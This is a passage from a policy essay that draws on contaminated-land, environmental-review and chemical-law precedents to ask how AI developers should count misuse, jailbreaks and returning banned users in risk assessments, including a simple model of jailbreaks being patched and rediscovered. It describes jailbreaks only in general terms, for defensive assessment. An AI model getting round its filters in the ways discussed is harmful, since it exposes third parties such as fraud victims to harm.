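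Whether this made the land contaminated depended on how likely people were to get in. Councils sort risks to health into four categories, and only the first two justify designation. Nathanail advised that the land belonged in Category 1, the most serious, if public access was reasonably likely, and in Category 4, for low or no risk, if it was not. He left the council to judge how likely access was.

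Firefighters had been squeezing through a gap where a new fence met an old one. He also recorded that the council still considered the site secure, because the fence "looks inaccessible" and the public had no motive to try to get in. This argument is weak because exploring is usually enough of a motive for children, as it was for the boy on his bicycle in 2011.

By October the council had a stronger case. Longman and Richardson drew on three years of frequent visits. In 2023 officers had found signs that people were climbing over a low bank of earth at the south-east entrance to dump rubbish. The owner put up a gate and fencing there in November 2024 and closed the remaining gaps in July 2025. Most of the rest of the boundary lay behind brambles, a ditch, a watercourse or a steep bank of waste. The officers knew of no injury since 2011.

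They concluded that trespass was unlikely, without claiming it was impossible, and placed this risk in Category 3. The soil results did not change this conclusion. The consultants had compared the results with safety levels for a public park, which assume frequent visits. According to Nathanail, the levels assume that most children visit for two hours a day on 170 days a year, far more time than any trespasser was likely to spend at Arnolds Field.

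The officers recommended designation because of the smoke. A study had found about one extra GP appointment for every five fire days among local people with long-term respiratory conditions. Nathanail thought this did not meet the legal test, but the officers disagreed. They also gave weight to residents' distress, the prospect of more fires and the uncertainty of the evidence, and placed the smoke in Category 2. *Toxic landfill site at Launders Lane designated as contaminated by Havering Council* (2025), a post by the residents' solicitors, Mishcon de Reya, reported on 24 October that the council had formally designated the land.

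The officers therefore considered trespassers at every stage, but trespassers had little effect on the result because the officers expected so few of them. The illegal waste had a much larger effect. A strict rule against counting unlawful conduct might have removed both the waste and the smoke from the assessment. Under Part 2A, the council assesses what is in the ground and whom it could harm. It considers who should clean up the land only after designating it.

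### The Superfund baseline

American assessors also count trespassers, but they treat fences differently. Superfund is the federal programme for cleaning up the country's worst hazardous waste sites. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (1989), assessors begin with a "baseline" estimate of the harm a site could do if nobody acted to control it.

Where trespass is plausible, assessors estimate the trespassers' ages, how often they come, how long they stay and how much soil they might swallow. Assessors use the highest exposure reasonably expected at the site, which excludes the man with his vegetables but includes a teenager who goes there most weekends. Unlike an English council, they also consider plausible future uses, such as housing.

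The agency said in 1990 that the baseline should leave out "institutional controls", such as a legal restriction on building homes. It considers new fences and legal restrictions later, when it compares ways of reducing the risk. Otherwise a site could appear safe because of a fence that nobody had built or promised to maintain.

Without a fence, a dozen children would play at the dye factory most afternoons, and the baseline would include them all. With the fence, the estimate falls to two children who climb over once or twice. In a misuse risk assessment, the first figure corresponds to inherent risk, which is the risk assuming no safeguards, and the second to residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The difference between the two figures is the reduction that depends on the fence.

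If the fence is sound and maintained, the baseline of a dozen children is not a forecast, and a council that treated it as one would waste money on the factory that it could spend on a worse site. But the council can't use an estimate that assumes the fence will hold to work out what would happen if it fell down.

The Havering officers made a similar point about the fire brigade, whose repeated visits kept the smoke from being worse. Longman and Richardson treated the pressure on public services as a reason to act, rather than taking the visits for granted and reporting only the remaining smoke.

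### What carries over to AI

Most of the parts of a land assessment have a rough counterpart in the letter-writing company's problem with fake bank letters.

| Contaminated land | Letter-writing chatbot |
|---|---|
| Arsenic in the soil | The ability to imitate a bank's letters |
| A child swallowing soil | A pensioner believing a fake letter |
| A "keep out" sign | The usage policy |
| A fence | A filter or other safeguard |
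| A gap in the fence | A jailbreak |
| Planning permission | The company's approval before a customer gets a new feature |

A council officer who left out children because a sign prohibited entry would be misapplying paragraph 3.5, the rule on informal use. The same reasoning counts against the company's first assessor, who left out the fraudsters because the terms forbid impersonation.

She might do better to cite paragraph 3.7. If councils can assume that builders obey their planning conditions, perhaps a developer can assume that users obey its terms. For this purpose, though, a usage policy is much closer to the sign on the fence than to a planning condition, because planners see an application before anyone builds, while nobody reviews a fraudster's plan before he types his request.

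Some AI uses have an equivalent of planning permission. Suppose the company plans a feature that posts 10,000 letters at once, and will switch it on only for businesses that its staff have checked. The assessment of the ordinary chatbot can reasonably leave that feature out, provided that customers can't reach it and that the company assesses it before giving anyone access. If the feature is already available to everybody and the terms forbid its use without approval, that rule is only the equivalent of another sign. Arnolds Field shows that even a formal permission needs enforcing.

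A risk assessment should credit safeguards for the misuse they prevent, as it would credit a fence for keeping children out. The company should look for gaps in its safeguards and also estimate the harm without them. If fraud would cost £10 million a year without a filter and £4 million with one, the filter prevents £6 million of harm a year, but much of that benefit could disappear if a jailbreak becomes widely known.

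The company can use paragraph 3.16 to keep its list of uses manageable. Fraud using a jailbreak copied from a forum is reasonably likely, but the company can probably leave out cases where a fraudster bribes an engineer to remove the filter just to send a few bank letters.

### Where the comparison fails

Land stays in one place, so the Havering officers could walk along the boundary and look for footprints. An AI developer's users may be anywhere, and the developer may not see them at all if they run the model on their own computers. A gap in the fence around one site also doesn't affect other sites, whereas a published jailbreak can work for every user of a model at once, although the developer of an online service can also block it for everyone at once.

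The number of users matters even more. Suppose one person in 100,000 would do something terrible given the chance. A site with 20 trespassers a year would get such a person about once in 5,000 years, so the council could fairly call the danger hypothetical. A chatbot with a million users would have about ten. A developer that borrows the "reasonably likely" test therefore has to apply it to all its users together. If it asks only whether a typical user would do such a thing, it will leave out nearly every serious misuse.

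Trespassers also don't usually want the contaminant. Most children who found arsenic in a dye factory would leave it alone, whereas someone who wants a chemical weapon is looking for the most dangerous help a chatbot can give. If one route is closed, they may try another, so a safeguard that stops curious users may not stop them.

Part 2A also starts from a less cautious presumption than a developer should. Councils must presume that land is not contaminated until they have reason to think otherwise, partly because designation can impose heavy costs on owners and lower the value of people's homes. People may already live on the land, whereas a developer deciding whether to release a new model can still wait, so it has less reason to presume that the model is safe.

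Finally, a trespasser on polluted land mostly endangers himself. Some people think that he has accepted the risk, at least if he is an adult, and would spend less on protecting him than on protecting people who live nearby. Of the four test cases, the eleven-year-old with a companion chatbot is most like the trespasser, because she breaks a rule to get access and may be hurt herself. The fraudster's victims are more like the people of Rainham, who can breathe the smoke from Arnolds Field without going near the site.

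## How environmental review and chemical regulation treat illegal conduct

Havering's officers counted the illegally dumped waste at Arnolds Field because they were assessing the whole risk from the site. Officials who review a proposed quarry or airport estimate only how much the project would change its surroundings. They measure that change against a baseline, which is a description of the surroundings without the project. If somebody has already damaged the land illegally, including that damage in the baseline can make the project look less harmful than it would on undamaged land.

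### Illegal damage in the baseline

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires public agencies to study a project's significant environmental effects before approving it. Under the state's guidelines, the baseline is normally the physical conditions that exist when the study begins.

*Riverwatch v. County of San Diego*, a 1999 California Court of Appeal case, concerned a company that wanted to dig a rock quarry near a river. The environmental report considered whether quarry noise would disturb the least Bell's vireo, a songbird. About 13 acres of possible vireo habitat lay just south of the site. The report predicted no effect on vireos, since nobody had seen any nearby, probably because the land had been cleared or disturbed. The US Fish and Wildlife Service objected that the company itself had broken up some of this land without authorisation.

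A trial judge ordered the county to use a baseline that took account of the earlier illegal activity. The California Court of Appeal reversed that part of the order, mainly for practical reasons. Such a baseline would require the people who write environmental reports to work out who had broken which law and when, and their findings might conflict with those of enforcement agencies or add unfairly to the penalties. The court preferred to leave past offences to those agencies, which could also comment on the new project. The Army Corps of Engineers had already taken action over the land and confirmed that the land now complied with federal law.

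Three years later the same approach helped an airport, Sunset Skyranch, near Sacramento. In 1971 it had a dirt strip, one hangar and four or five aeroplanes. Its county permit expired in 1973, but it kept growing, and by 1992 it had a paved runway, 71 aircraft and about 30,000 take-offs and landings a year. In 1997 the operators applied for a permit that would also let them build about 24 more hangars. The county found that the project would add no noise or danger to what the airport already produced.

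In *Fat v. County of Sacramento* (2002), the California Court of Appeal upheld the county's use of a 1997 baseline in its environmental review of an airport. Neighbours had argued for a baseline of 1970, the year CEQA was enacted. They relied on a 1985 case in which a court stopped races at a fairground track because nobody had reviewed the track's effects when it was upgraded twelve years earlier. CP&DR's *Unpermitted Activity Doesn't Alter Baseline for Review, Court Rules* (2002), a planning newsletter's report, describes the earlier case law as conflicting. The court thought the county could reasonably treat the application as a chance to bring the airport under some supervision at last.

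It would be easy to read these cases as victories for counting illegal conduct, because both baselines included its results. But the agencies were measuring a difference:

harm attributed to the project = harm with the project − harm in the baseline

The more existing activity a baseline includes, therefore, the less harm is attributed to a new permit. More than 60 extra aircraft and their noise would have been attributed to the airport's permit under a 1971 baseline. The 1997 baseline already included those aircraft, so none were attributed to the permit, even though no county permit had ever allowed them. At the quarry, the review found that no birds would be harmed partly because the land had already been cleared.

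Courts normally include existing unlawful pollution in the baseline because a baseline should describe actual conditions, not because they want to favour lawbreakers. For the same reason, they leave out pollution that a permit allows but that isn't occurring. In the California Supreme Court's *Communities for a Better Environment v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2010), an oil refinery wanted a baseline set by what its permits allowed. Its new project would run its boilers harder and add an estimated 201 to 420 pounds of nitrogen oxides a day. The regulator normally treated anything above 55 pounds as significant, but it had counted none of this increase because each boiler would stay within its permit. The court rejected this approach and cited both earlier cases for the principle that a baseline should describe actual conditions.

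An AI developer faces the same problem whenever it updates a product that people already misuse. Suppose 400 fraudsters a year use the letter-writing company's chatbot despite the ban on impersonation, and each does £10,000 of damage with it. A new version would write more convincing letters and attract another 50. Compared with the existing version, the update adds £500,000 of harm a year, which is below the company's £1 million limit. Ten such updates could each pass while annual fraud rose from £4 million to £9 million.

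The £500,000 is the right figure if the old version will stay on sale whatever the company decides. But the company could also withdraw or repair the old version, so it should report the total as well as the change, especially where its own product created the baseline. The same caution applies to marginal risk, which also depends on what an assessor assumes people could already do.

California's approach also assumes that someone else will deal with the earlier offence. That assumption was reasonable at the quarry, where the Army Corps had acted, but weaker at an airport that had expanded for more than two decades without county approval. When people misuse a chatbot, the developer is often the only organisation that can see it.

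### Attacks on nuclear sites

The quarry and airport cases involved past offences, but an assessor of AI misuse mostly has to predict future ones. American courts have disagreed about whether an environmental review must predict future offences.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, including the licences they grant, but does not dictate their decisions. In December 2001 the owner of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California applied for a licence to store its spent fuel on site. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study how a terrorist attack on the storage site would affect the environment, but the NRC refused.

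The Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), a decision of the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected all four of the NRC's reasons:

- The NRC argued that an attack was too far removed from the expected consequences of granting a licence. The court asked whether an attack was "remote and highly speculative" and found that the NRC could hardly call it that while reviewing its security from "top to bottom" against the same threat.
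- The NRC argued that nobody could calculate the probability of an attack. The court replied that the agency could still study the likely methods, the site's weak points and the radiation that might escape. It had required nuclear plants to plan for a hypothetical attack since 1977.
- The NRC argued that NEPA does not require a study of the worst case. The court agreed, but the group had asked for the range of likely effects, which is a different thing.
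- The NRC argued that a public process was the wrong place for sensitive information. The court thought this might justify keeping parts of the study secret, but not refusing to do one.

An agency could satisfy the ruling by seriously considering an attack, even if it then concluded that the risk was small. The NRC wrote a supplementary assessment, and the group challenged that too but lost in the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011). The Navy later had to consider an attack on a site it owned in the centre of San Diego, and the Ninth Circuit accepted its study in *San Diego Navy Broadway Complex Coalition v. USDOD*.

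Three years after the Diablo Canyon ruling, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, took the opposite view. The state wanted the NRC to study an air attack on the Oyster Creek nuclear plant before renewing the plant's licence for twenty years. The court held in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009) that the NRC didn't have to.

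Much of the disagreement concerned a 1983 Supreme Court decision about Three Mile Island, the plant that had a serious accident in 1979. Local residents wanted the NRC to consider how fear of another accident would affect their mental health if the plant's other reactor restarted. The Court required a "reasonably close causal relationship" between a change in the physical environment and its effect, and found the connection to residents' mental health too distant. The Ninth Circuit thought this test did not apply to Diablo Canyon, because the dispute there was about an earlier step, whether granting a licence could lead to a terrorist attack in the first place.

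The Third Circuit applied the test anyway, and drew the line roughly where an agency's control ends. The NRC decides whether a plant's equipment is safe, but does not control the airspace above the plant. An air attack would also require someone else to commit a crime and every agency responsible for preventing it to fail. The court drew support from negligence law, under which a crime by a third party usually breaks the chain of causation. An exception applies where someone should have realised that they were creating an opportunity for crime, for example through "temptations to which a recognizable percentage of humanity is likely to yield".

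The court gave a separate reason that would have been enough on its own. The NRC had already studied severe accidents, both at nuclear plants in general and at Oyster Creek, and concluded that sabotage would have no worse effects than those accidents. New Jersey had offered no evidence to the contrary. The ruling allowed the NRC to leave terrorism out of one document, but the court noted that the agency still had security duties under another statute.

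Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism*, a comment by environmental lawyers on the ruling, found the court's reasoning on causation troubling because the court had not considered NEPA's purpose. This is a strong objection, since negligence rules help courts decide who should pay for an injury, while an environmental review is meant to inform a decision that nobody has made yet.

A developer would have trouble using even the New Jersey ruling to leave fraud out of its risk assessment. The NRC does not control aircraft, but the letter-writing company trains or chooses the model, runs the filter and can close accounts. It would have less control if it published the model's weights, but it would still control the decision to publish them. The exception for temptation also fits poorly at this scale, because only 400 of the company's million users, or 0.04%, are fraudsters. That may be too few to count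 as a recognisable percentage of humanity, even though they would take £4 million.

The developer could make better use of the argument about earlier studies. If it has already estimated the harm from fake bank letters, it can add each new jailbreak to that estimate instead of starting again, unless the jailbreak makes fraud more common or more damaging.

Under an older decision, an environmental review can leave out a crime that another agency is better placed to consider. In 1982 the bureau that taxed alcohol approved plastic liquor bottles, and makers of glass bottles complained that its environmental assessment had ignored the risk of criminals tampering with the plastic. The Food and Drug Administration was responsible for the safety of the bottles and had approved the plastic for alcoholic drinks in 1973. In *Glass Packaging Institute v. Regan* (1984), the D.C. Circuit found nothing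 wrong with the assessment. It warned against moving duties from expert agencies to unqualified ones, in a passage that the Third Circuit later quoted.

### The Supreme Court on separate projects

In 2025 the Supreme Court decided a case about the effects of other projects connected with an 88-mile railway in Utah. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that NEPA did not require the railway's regulator to consider projects "separate in time or place" from the line, and that judges must give agencies substantial deference in these cases. All eight justices who took part agreed on the result, three of them in a separate opinion.

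Kranz and Perls's Harvard analysis (2025) explains that the exclusion is strongest where the other project is outside the agency's authority or a private party starts it. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* quotes and criticises the Court's reasoning that a separate project "breaks the chain of proximate causation". Before the decision, Legal Planet's *NEPA in the Supreme Court Part III* (2024) argued that a foreseeable act by someone else does not normally break that chain even in negligence law, and that NEPA should not be stricter.

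The case was not about crime, so it did not directly settle the disagreement over terrorism. A terrorist attack is also hard to describe as a separate project, since it would strike the site that the agency licensed. Still, the decision probably helps an agency that wants to leave such attacks out of its review. It relies on the kind of causation that the Third Circuit used and the Ninth Circuit thought irrelevant, and it requires judges to defer to an agency's choice of what to study. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, it breaks little new ground.

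An AI developer could borrow the rule for some harms. If another company builds a debt-collection service that uses the developer's letter-writing chatbot to address envelopes, the developer can reasonably leave the service's other failings to that company. A fraudster's letter is different because the chatbot writes it. Judges' deference to agencies is less useful to a developer, because it rests partly on the agencies' expertise and public duties, whereas a company assessing its own product has a financial interest in the answer.

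### Instructions that farmers could not follow

Most people who break a product's rules do so because they are busy or the rules are hard to follow, not because they are terrorists or fraudsters. The Ninth Circuit considered such users in a case about a weedkiller.

Dicamba kills broad-leaved weeds, but also ordinary soybeans. After Monsanto developed soybeans and cotton that tolerate it, farmers began spraying it over their growing crops in summer, when it can evaporate and drift onto a neighbour's fields. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved this use in 2016 and renewed the approval in 2018 with a longer set of legally binding instructions on the label. For example, farmers could spray only when the wind was between 3 and 10 miles an hour, and not in the early morning or the evening.

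In *National Family Farm Coalition v. EPA* (2020), the court cancelled the registrations of three dicamba products, partly because the EPA had relied on label instructions to limit the damage without considering evidence that farmers were unlikely to follow them. Even a careful farmer would have found the instructions difficult to follow. If the wind was unsuitable for two days when his weeds were about to grow too tall to kill, he had to either violate the label or risk his crop.

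The court objected that the EPA had credited the label with preventing damage without checking whether people could follow it. It did not hold that the EPA must always expect people to disobey labels. The objection fits the federal pesticide statute, where one test for registration is whether a product will cause unreasonable harm when used in line with "widespread and commonly recognized practice". That practice may differ from the label's instructions to farmers.

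The EPA approved dicamba again that October, with earlier cut-off dates and wider buffer zones. It still received about 3,500 reports of damage from the 2021 season. In February 2024 a federal court in Arizona cancelled those registrations too, this time because the EPA had not given the public a proper chance to comment. In February 2026 the agency approved the products for two more growing seasons, with further limits on how much farmers may spray and at what temperatures.

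AI developers also write instructions that their customers may be unable to follow. Suppose the letter-writing company sells its chatbot to a housing association on condition that a member of staff reads every letter before it goes out. The association sends 800 letters a day and has one person read them. At two minutes a letter, each day's letters would take her more than 26 hours. An assessor who assumes that she will catch the errors makes the same mistake as the EPA. The assessor should instead estimate how many letters she will actually read, and the company should either change the condition or find a safeguard that doesn't depend on her.

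### Intentional misuse of chemicals

The EPA also regulates industrial and household chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which requires it to evaluate a chemical's risks under its "conditions of use". These are the circumstances in which the head of the agency determines that the chemical is "intended, known, or reasonably foreseen" to be made, processed, distributed, used or disposed of.

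The EPA takes the position that "conditions of use" under the Toxic Substances Control Act do not include intentional misuse, such as inhaling the gas from an aerosol can to get high. A literal reading of the definition would probably include this example, since people have done it for decades and some cans carry a warning against it. The EPA has relied on a Senate committee's report on an earlier version of the 2016 amendments to the Act, which said the phrase was not meant to cover intentional misuse. The definition also gives the head of the agency some discretion over what to include.

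This is the clearest precedent for leaving deliberate misuse out of a risk assessment, and a developer might want to copy it. But it rests on evidence of what Congress wanted from one statute, not on a finding that the misuse is rare or harmless. An agency that must evaluate thousands of chemicals also has good reason to focus on the exposures of workers and ordinary customers, which a chemicals regulator is best placed to reduce.

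The EPA includes some unlawful conduct in its chemical risk assessments. Suppose 1,000 people clean metal parts with a solvent, and their employers must give them respirators that block 90% of the vapour. If everyone wears one, the average worker breathes in 10% of the vapour they would without it. If 200 of them have no respirator because their employers ignore the rules, those workers breathe in the full amount, and the average across all 1,000 rises to 28%.

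In 2021 the EPA announced that it would stop assuming that workers always have protective equipment, partly because some employers break workplace safety rules. Its 2024 rule on evaluating chemicals adopted this approach and also required the agency to cover all of a chemical's conditions of use and reach one overall conclusion about the chemical. In September 2025, under a new administration, the agency proposed to reverse much of this. It would again take protective equipment into account when judging a risk, reach a separate conclusion on each use, and have more freedom to choose which uses to evaluate.

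The 2024 approach counted an employer's offence but not a teenager's inhaling, although both were well known. The 28% figure is the more useful model for AI because it includes the protection from respirators only for workers who wear them.

### Digging up radioactive waste

People who bury radioactive waste have to consider what others may do to it long after any law against digging has been forgotten. They distinguish between someone who digs into the waste by accident and someone who digs knowing what is there.

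American rules for low-level radioactive waste require a disposal site to protect anyone who inadvertently intrudes after the owner stops actively controlling it. The site's designers may not rely on such controls for more than 100 years after closure. For the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository deep in the salt beds of New Mexico, the assessment covers 10,000 years. The EPA's rules direct assessors to treat accidental intrusion by people drilling for oil or other resources as the most severe form of human intrusion. Assessors estimate how often it will happen from the number of deep holes drilled in the surrounding region over the past 100 years.

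The repository will also have markers to warn people away. The EPA's rules allowed the operator to claim that the markers would reduce drilling for a few hundred years, but not that they would prevent it. When the EPA certified the repository in 1998, it refused to give the markers any credit. An English council would give more credit to a sound fence, but the EPA's stricter view is reasonable because nobody knows what language future drillers will speak.

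Assessors of waste repositories commonly leave out people who dig up the waste on purpose. The usual reason is that someone who knows the danger and digs anyway takes responsibility for the result. It would also be very hard to predict what people will want from the waste in 5,000 years, or to design a repository that their technology could not open. They might also have a good use for the waste.

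The argument that people who knowingly dig up nuclear waste are responsible for the consequences works best if they harm only themselves. If they bring the waste to the surface, their neighbours may breathe the dust without having accepted the risk. While governments still guard nuclear material, security agencies deal with thieves who want it for a weapon, but they can't do so for 10,000 years. Assessments leave these thieves out of the later period mainly because nobody can estimate what they will do. AI developers usually forecast only the next year or two and have records of what users did last month, so they have much less excuse for leaving out misuse.

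### What decided each case

Most of these results depended on how likely the conduct was, how distant it was from the decision under review, who would be harmed, and whether another authority was dealing with it. The table gives the most important factor in each case, though several rulings relied on more than one.

| Conduct | How the assessor treats it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier illegal clearing by a quarry, or growth of an airport without a permit | Includes it in the baseline, so the new project is not blamed for it | Another authority |
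| Terrorist attack on the Diablo Canyon fuel store | Must consider it | Likelihood |
| Air attack on the Oyster Creek plant | May leave it out | Causal distance |
| Criminal tampering with liquor bottles | May leave it out | Another authority |
| Farmers breaking the instructions for dicamba | Must consider it | Likelihood |
| Employers failing to provide respirators | Counts it, under the EPA's 2024 rule | Likelihood |
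| Inhaling chemicals to get high | Leaves it out | Evidence of what Congress intended |
| Accidental drilling into radioactive waste | Counts it | Likelihood |
| Deliberately digging up radioactive waste | Usually leaves it out | Who is harmed |

None of the exclusions was made simply because the conduct was illegal. The railway case fits this pattern, since it let the regulator ignore projects that could be lawful. Where assessors had to count unlawful conduct, it was because they had good evidence that it would happen.

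Likelihood is the easiest factor to apply to AI. Causal distance is harder to apply because the developer's own product generates the harmful letter or computer program. Considering who is harmed helps a developer only when the user, like an adult trespasser, knows the danger and puts nobody else at risk.

A developer that wants to leave a misuse to another authority should be able to name the organisation that is assessing it. The NRC could point to its own security review, and the tax bureau could point to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of the plastic. Leaving fraud to the police doesn't meet this standard, because they usually act after the victim has lost money and don't estimate how much fraud a new chatbot will cause. But a government laboratory with secret knowledge of chemical weapons, for example, might test a model before release. The developer could then use the laboratory's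 findings in its own estimate instead of repeating the tests.

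## How to treat uses that are likely to cease

A developer may accept that a misuse belongs in its assessment but argue that the misuse is about to stop. The letter-writing company could argue this because it expects an update in three months. The English guidance on contaminated land has a rule for uses that are about to end.

### Paragraph 3.6

English councils assess land in its current use, even if that use will end next spring. Under paragraph 3.6 of Defra's guidance, a council deciding what period to assess should take into account "any evidence" that the use will cease "in the relevant foreseeable future". The guidance gives the example of a use that will cease within the exposure period assumed for the people at risk.

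Suppose a family rents a cottage with lead in the vegetable garden, and the council would normally assess a young child's exposure over six years. The landlord has signed a contract to demolish the cottage in twelve months. The council can then assess one year of exposure from the vegetables instead of six, but it can't leave them out, because the child will be eating them this summer. If the demolition were ten years away, paragraph 3.6 would change nothing, since the six-year assessment period would end first.

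A shorter period helps most where harm builds up gradually. It helps less where a single visit can cause serious injury, as with a pit of hot ash. Closing the site in a year reduces the number of children who might fall in, but it doesn't make the burns less severe for a child who falls in before then.

AI misuse can cause harm that accumulates over time or harm that follows from a single use. Losses from fake bank letters add up month by month, so ending the letters in March instead of December saves a lot of money. Someone who wants a chemical weapon may need only one good answer, and he could get it before the developer fixes the relevant jailbreak, even if the developer expects to do so within three months.

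### Uses that outlast manufacture

American chemical law has had to deal with uses that continue after companies stop making the product. In 2017 the EPA said its risk evaluations would cover a use only if companies were still making, processing or distributing the chemical for it, or could be expected to. This left out what the agency called "legacy uses", such as asbestos insulation installed decades ago and still in walls. It also left out the future disposal of that insulation and waste already in the ground.

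Environmental groups and a trade union challenged this in *Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families v. USEPA*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2019. The EPA argued that the statute is forward-looking and that it can regulate a chemical only through its manufacture, processing or distribution. For example, the agency could stop companies from putting a flame retardant in new sofas, but it couldn't stop people from using old sofas that contain it.

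The court held that the EPA had to include legacy uses and their future disposal. The statute lists use and disposal separately from manufacture, and people are known to be using the lead pipes in a water system whether or not anybody still makes them. The court let the agency leave out waste that people had already thrown away, but a new spill or leak from that waste could still count.

The EPA therefore had to evaluate asbestos a second time. In November 2024, its *Risk Evaluation for Asbestos Part 2* found that disturbing and handling old asbestos poses an unreasonable risk to health. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Requests Information on Legacy Uses and Disposal of Asbestos* reports that in June 2026 the agency was still asking about work that disturbs the material, including work by self-employed people. The proposed rule is due in June 2027.

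When a developer stops offering a model for download, people who already downloaded it still have their copies. The assessor has to find out what they are doing with those copies.

### Uses that might come back

A use can also stop and then start again. By 2019 American companies no longer put asbestos in vinyl floor tiles, roofing felt and many other products, mostly because of health worries and changing tastes. But these uses were still legal under the Toxic Substances Control Act, and EPA explained that they "could have returned to the market at any time".

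The EPA closed this gap with a "significant new use rule", *Restrictions on Discontinued Uses of Asbestos* (2019). A company that wants to revive one of the discontinued uses must notify the agency at least 90 days in advance. It must then wait until the agency has reviewed the risk and decided what restrictions to impose, which could include a ban.

To write the rule, the EPA had to establish which uses had stopped. It searched trade and customs records, met with companies and industry groups, and asked the public for information several times. One company told the agency that it used imported asbestos gaskets to make titanium dioxide, and another confirmed that it imported asbestos brake blocks for oil drilling. The EPA kept both on its list of continuing uses. It had also expected to evaluate asbestos cement, woven products and packings as continuing uses, but it found nothing to confirm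 that these uses continued and moved them to the discontinued list.

A developer could adopt a similar rule for its own features. Suppose the letter-writing company removes a tool that copies a letterhead from a photograph, because fraudsters were using it. If a new manager wants to restore the tool for wedding invitations, someone should first estimate how much fraud would return.

This works for employees and business customers because the company can require them to ask first. The company can't rely on fraudsters to give 90 days' notice, so it has to watch for their return.

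### Ended, ending, moved or still doing harm

People say that a misuse "is going away" in several different situations, and an assessor should treat them differently.

| Situation | Example | What the assessor should count |
|---|---|---|
| The misuse has ended | The company has deleted the letterhead tool and nobody has a copy | Nothing further, unless the tool returns |
| The misuse is expected to end | An update is due in three months | Misuse until then, plus an allowance for a late or faulty update |
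| The misuse has moved | The fraudsters have switched to a rival's chatbot | Nothing for the first chatbot, but the victims may be no better off |
| The harm outlasts the misuse | The chatbot now refuses, but fraudsters saved the letters it wrote | The later harm from those letters |

The third situation can make a safeguard look better than it is. Suppose the update drives away all 400 fraudsters, and 300 of them steal just as much with a rival's chatbot. Fraud using the company's chatbot falls from £4 million a year to nothing, but pensioners still lose £3 million a year, so the update saves them only £1 million.

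An assessor who uses marginal risk should also apply it to the period before the update. If those 300 users could have used the rival all along, the company's chatbot added only £1 million of harm, and the company can't claim to have removed £4 million. If they moved to another of the company's own products, the company should count them under that product.

When harm outlasts the misuse, an end date limits the number of harmful acts but not the damage from each one. X's restrictions on Grok could stop people from making new pictures of women with it, but they could not recall copies that people had already saved. An assessor should therefore count the harm from a picture's later circulation, including any after the feature is removed, in the estimate for the month when the picture is made.

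### The arithmetic of closing and reopening

Suppose people use one jailbreak to misuse a chatbot 100 times a month, and the assessment covers twelve months. (These figures are also invented.) If nothing stops them, the total is simple:

100 × 12 = 1,200 misuses

Now suppose the developer is trying to close this route, and will succeed for good at some unknown time. It closes routes at a rate λ of 0.5 a month, which means that the average route lasts two months. The chance that the route is still open after *t* months is e^(−λt), or about 61% after one month and 5% after six. To find the expected number of misuses over *T* months, the assessor multiplies the monthly number *r* by that chance and adds up the results over the whole period:

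∫₀ᵀ r e^(−λt) dt = r(1 − e^(−λT))/λ = 100 × (1 − e^(−6))/0.5 ≈ 200 misuses

This is about the total expected from 100 misuses a month for two months. Nearly all of them happen early, so extending the assessment to two years would hardly change the total. Good evidence of a permanent fix can therefore cut the estimate by about five sixths.

However, people who lose one jailbreak often look for another. Suppose that whenever no route is open, a new one opens at a rate μ of 0.5 a month. The route is now always in one of two states, open or closed. The chance *p* that it is open falls as the developer closes routes and rises as people find new ones:

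dp/dt = −λp + μ(1 − p), starting from p = 1

The solution is:

p(t) = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)] e^(−(λ + μ)t)

With both rates at 0.5, this is ½ + ½e^(−t). Adding up the misuses as before gives:

rμT/(λ + μ) + rλ(1 − e^(−(λ + μ)T))/(λ + μ)² ≈ 600 + 50 = 650 misuses

The 600 comes from a route being open half the time in the long run. The other 50 comes from the year starting with a route already open.

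The developer works at the same speed in both calculations, and every individual fix holds. The second estimate is more than three times as high only because people find new routes. The gap also widens with time. Over two years, the estimate is still about 200 misuses with the permanent fix, but about 1,250 with new routes.

If the developer closed routes twice as quickly and people found new ones at the same rate, the total for the year would fall only from 650 to about 440. To reduce it much further, the developer would also have to make new routes harder to find, for example by fixing the weakness behind a whole family of jailbreaks.

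The model is crude because it assumes that both rates stay constant and that each new route attracts as many people as the last. A widely discussed jailbreak may last only days, while an obscure one may last a year with three users. A developer with good records should replace these assumptions with what it has observed.

### Patched jailbreaks

To estimate the closing rate, a developer needs to record when it first saw each jailbreak and when the jailbreak stopped working. The second date can be wrong if the developer tests only the exact wording it has blocked, since a small change may get past the block. The developer should also repeat old tests on each new version of the model, in case retraining has undone an earlier fix.

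Public evidence can supplement these records. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that collected jailbreaks from early 2023 to 2024. Logged-in users upvoted jailbreaks that worked, downvoted those that didn't, and could change their votes later. The paper uses the net vote as a signal of a jailbreak's success over time.

The votes show which jailbreaks were popular better than they show how long they lasted. Someone who voted for a jailbreak in March might not return to record that it had failed by June, so it could keep a high score after the developer had blocked it. The website also closed before today's models appeared. Repeated tests on the current model are much stronger evidence of how long a jailbreak lasts.

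### Banned accounts

After a company closes an account, its owner may open another. Suppose 100 fraudsters each start with one account, the company eventually closes every account, and after each closure there is a 60% chance that the owner opens a new one. The average fraudster will then use 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 accounts, and the company will close 250 in all. If the chance were 80%, the average would be five accounts and the company would close 500.

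The number of closed accounts thus doubles as bans become less effective. OpenAI's count of more than 40 disrupted networks, for example, reflects a good deal of enforcement but doesn't measure how many of the people involved stayed away. To measure that, a developer needs to link new accounts to old ones, perhaps through payment details or similar behaviour. It will miss some of the people who return, especially the careful ones, so it should treat the return rate it observes as a minimum.

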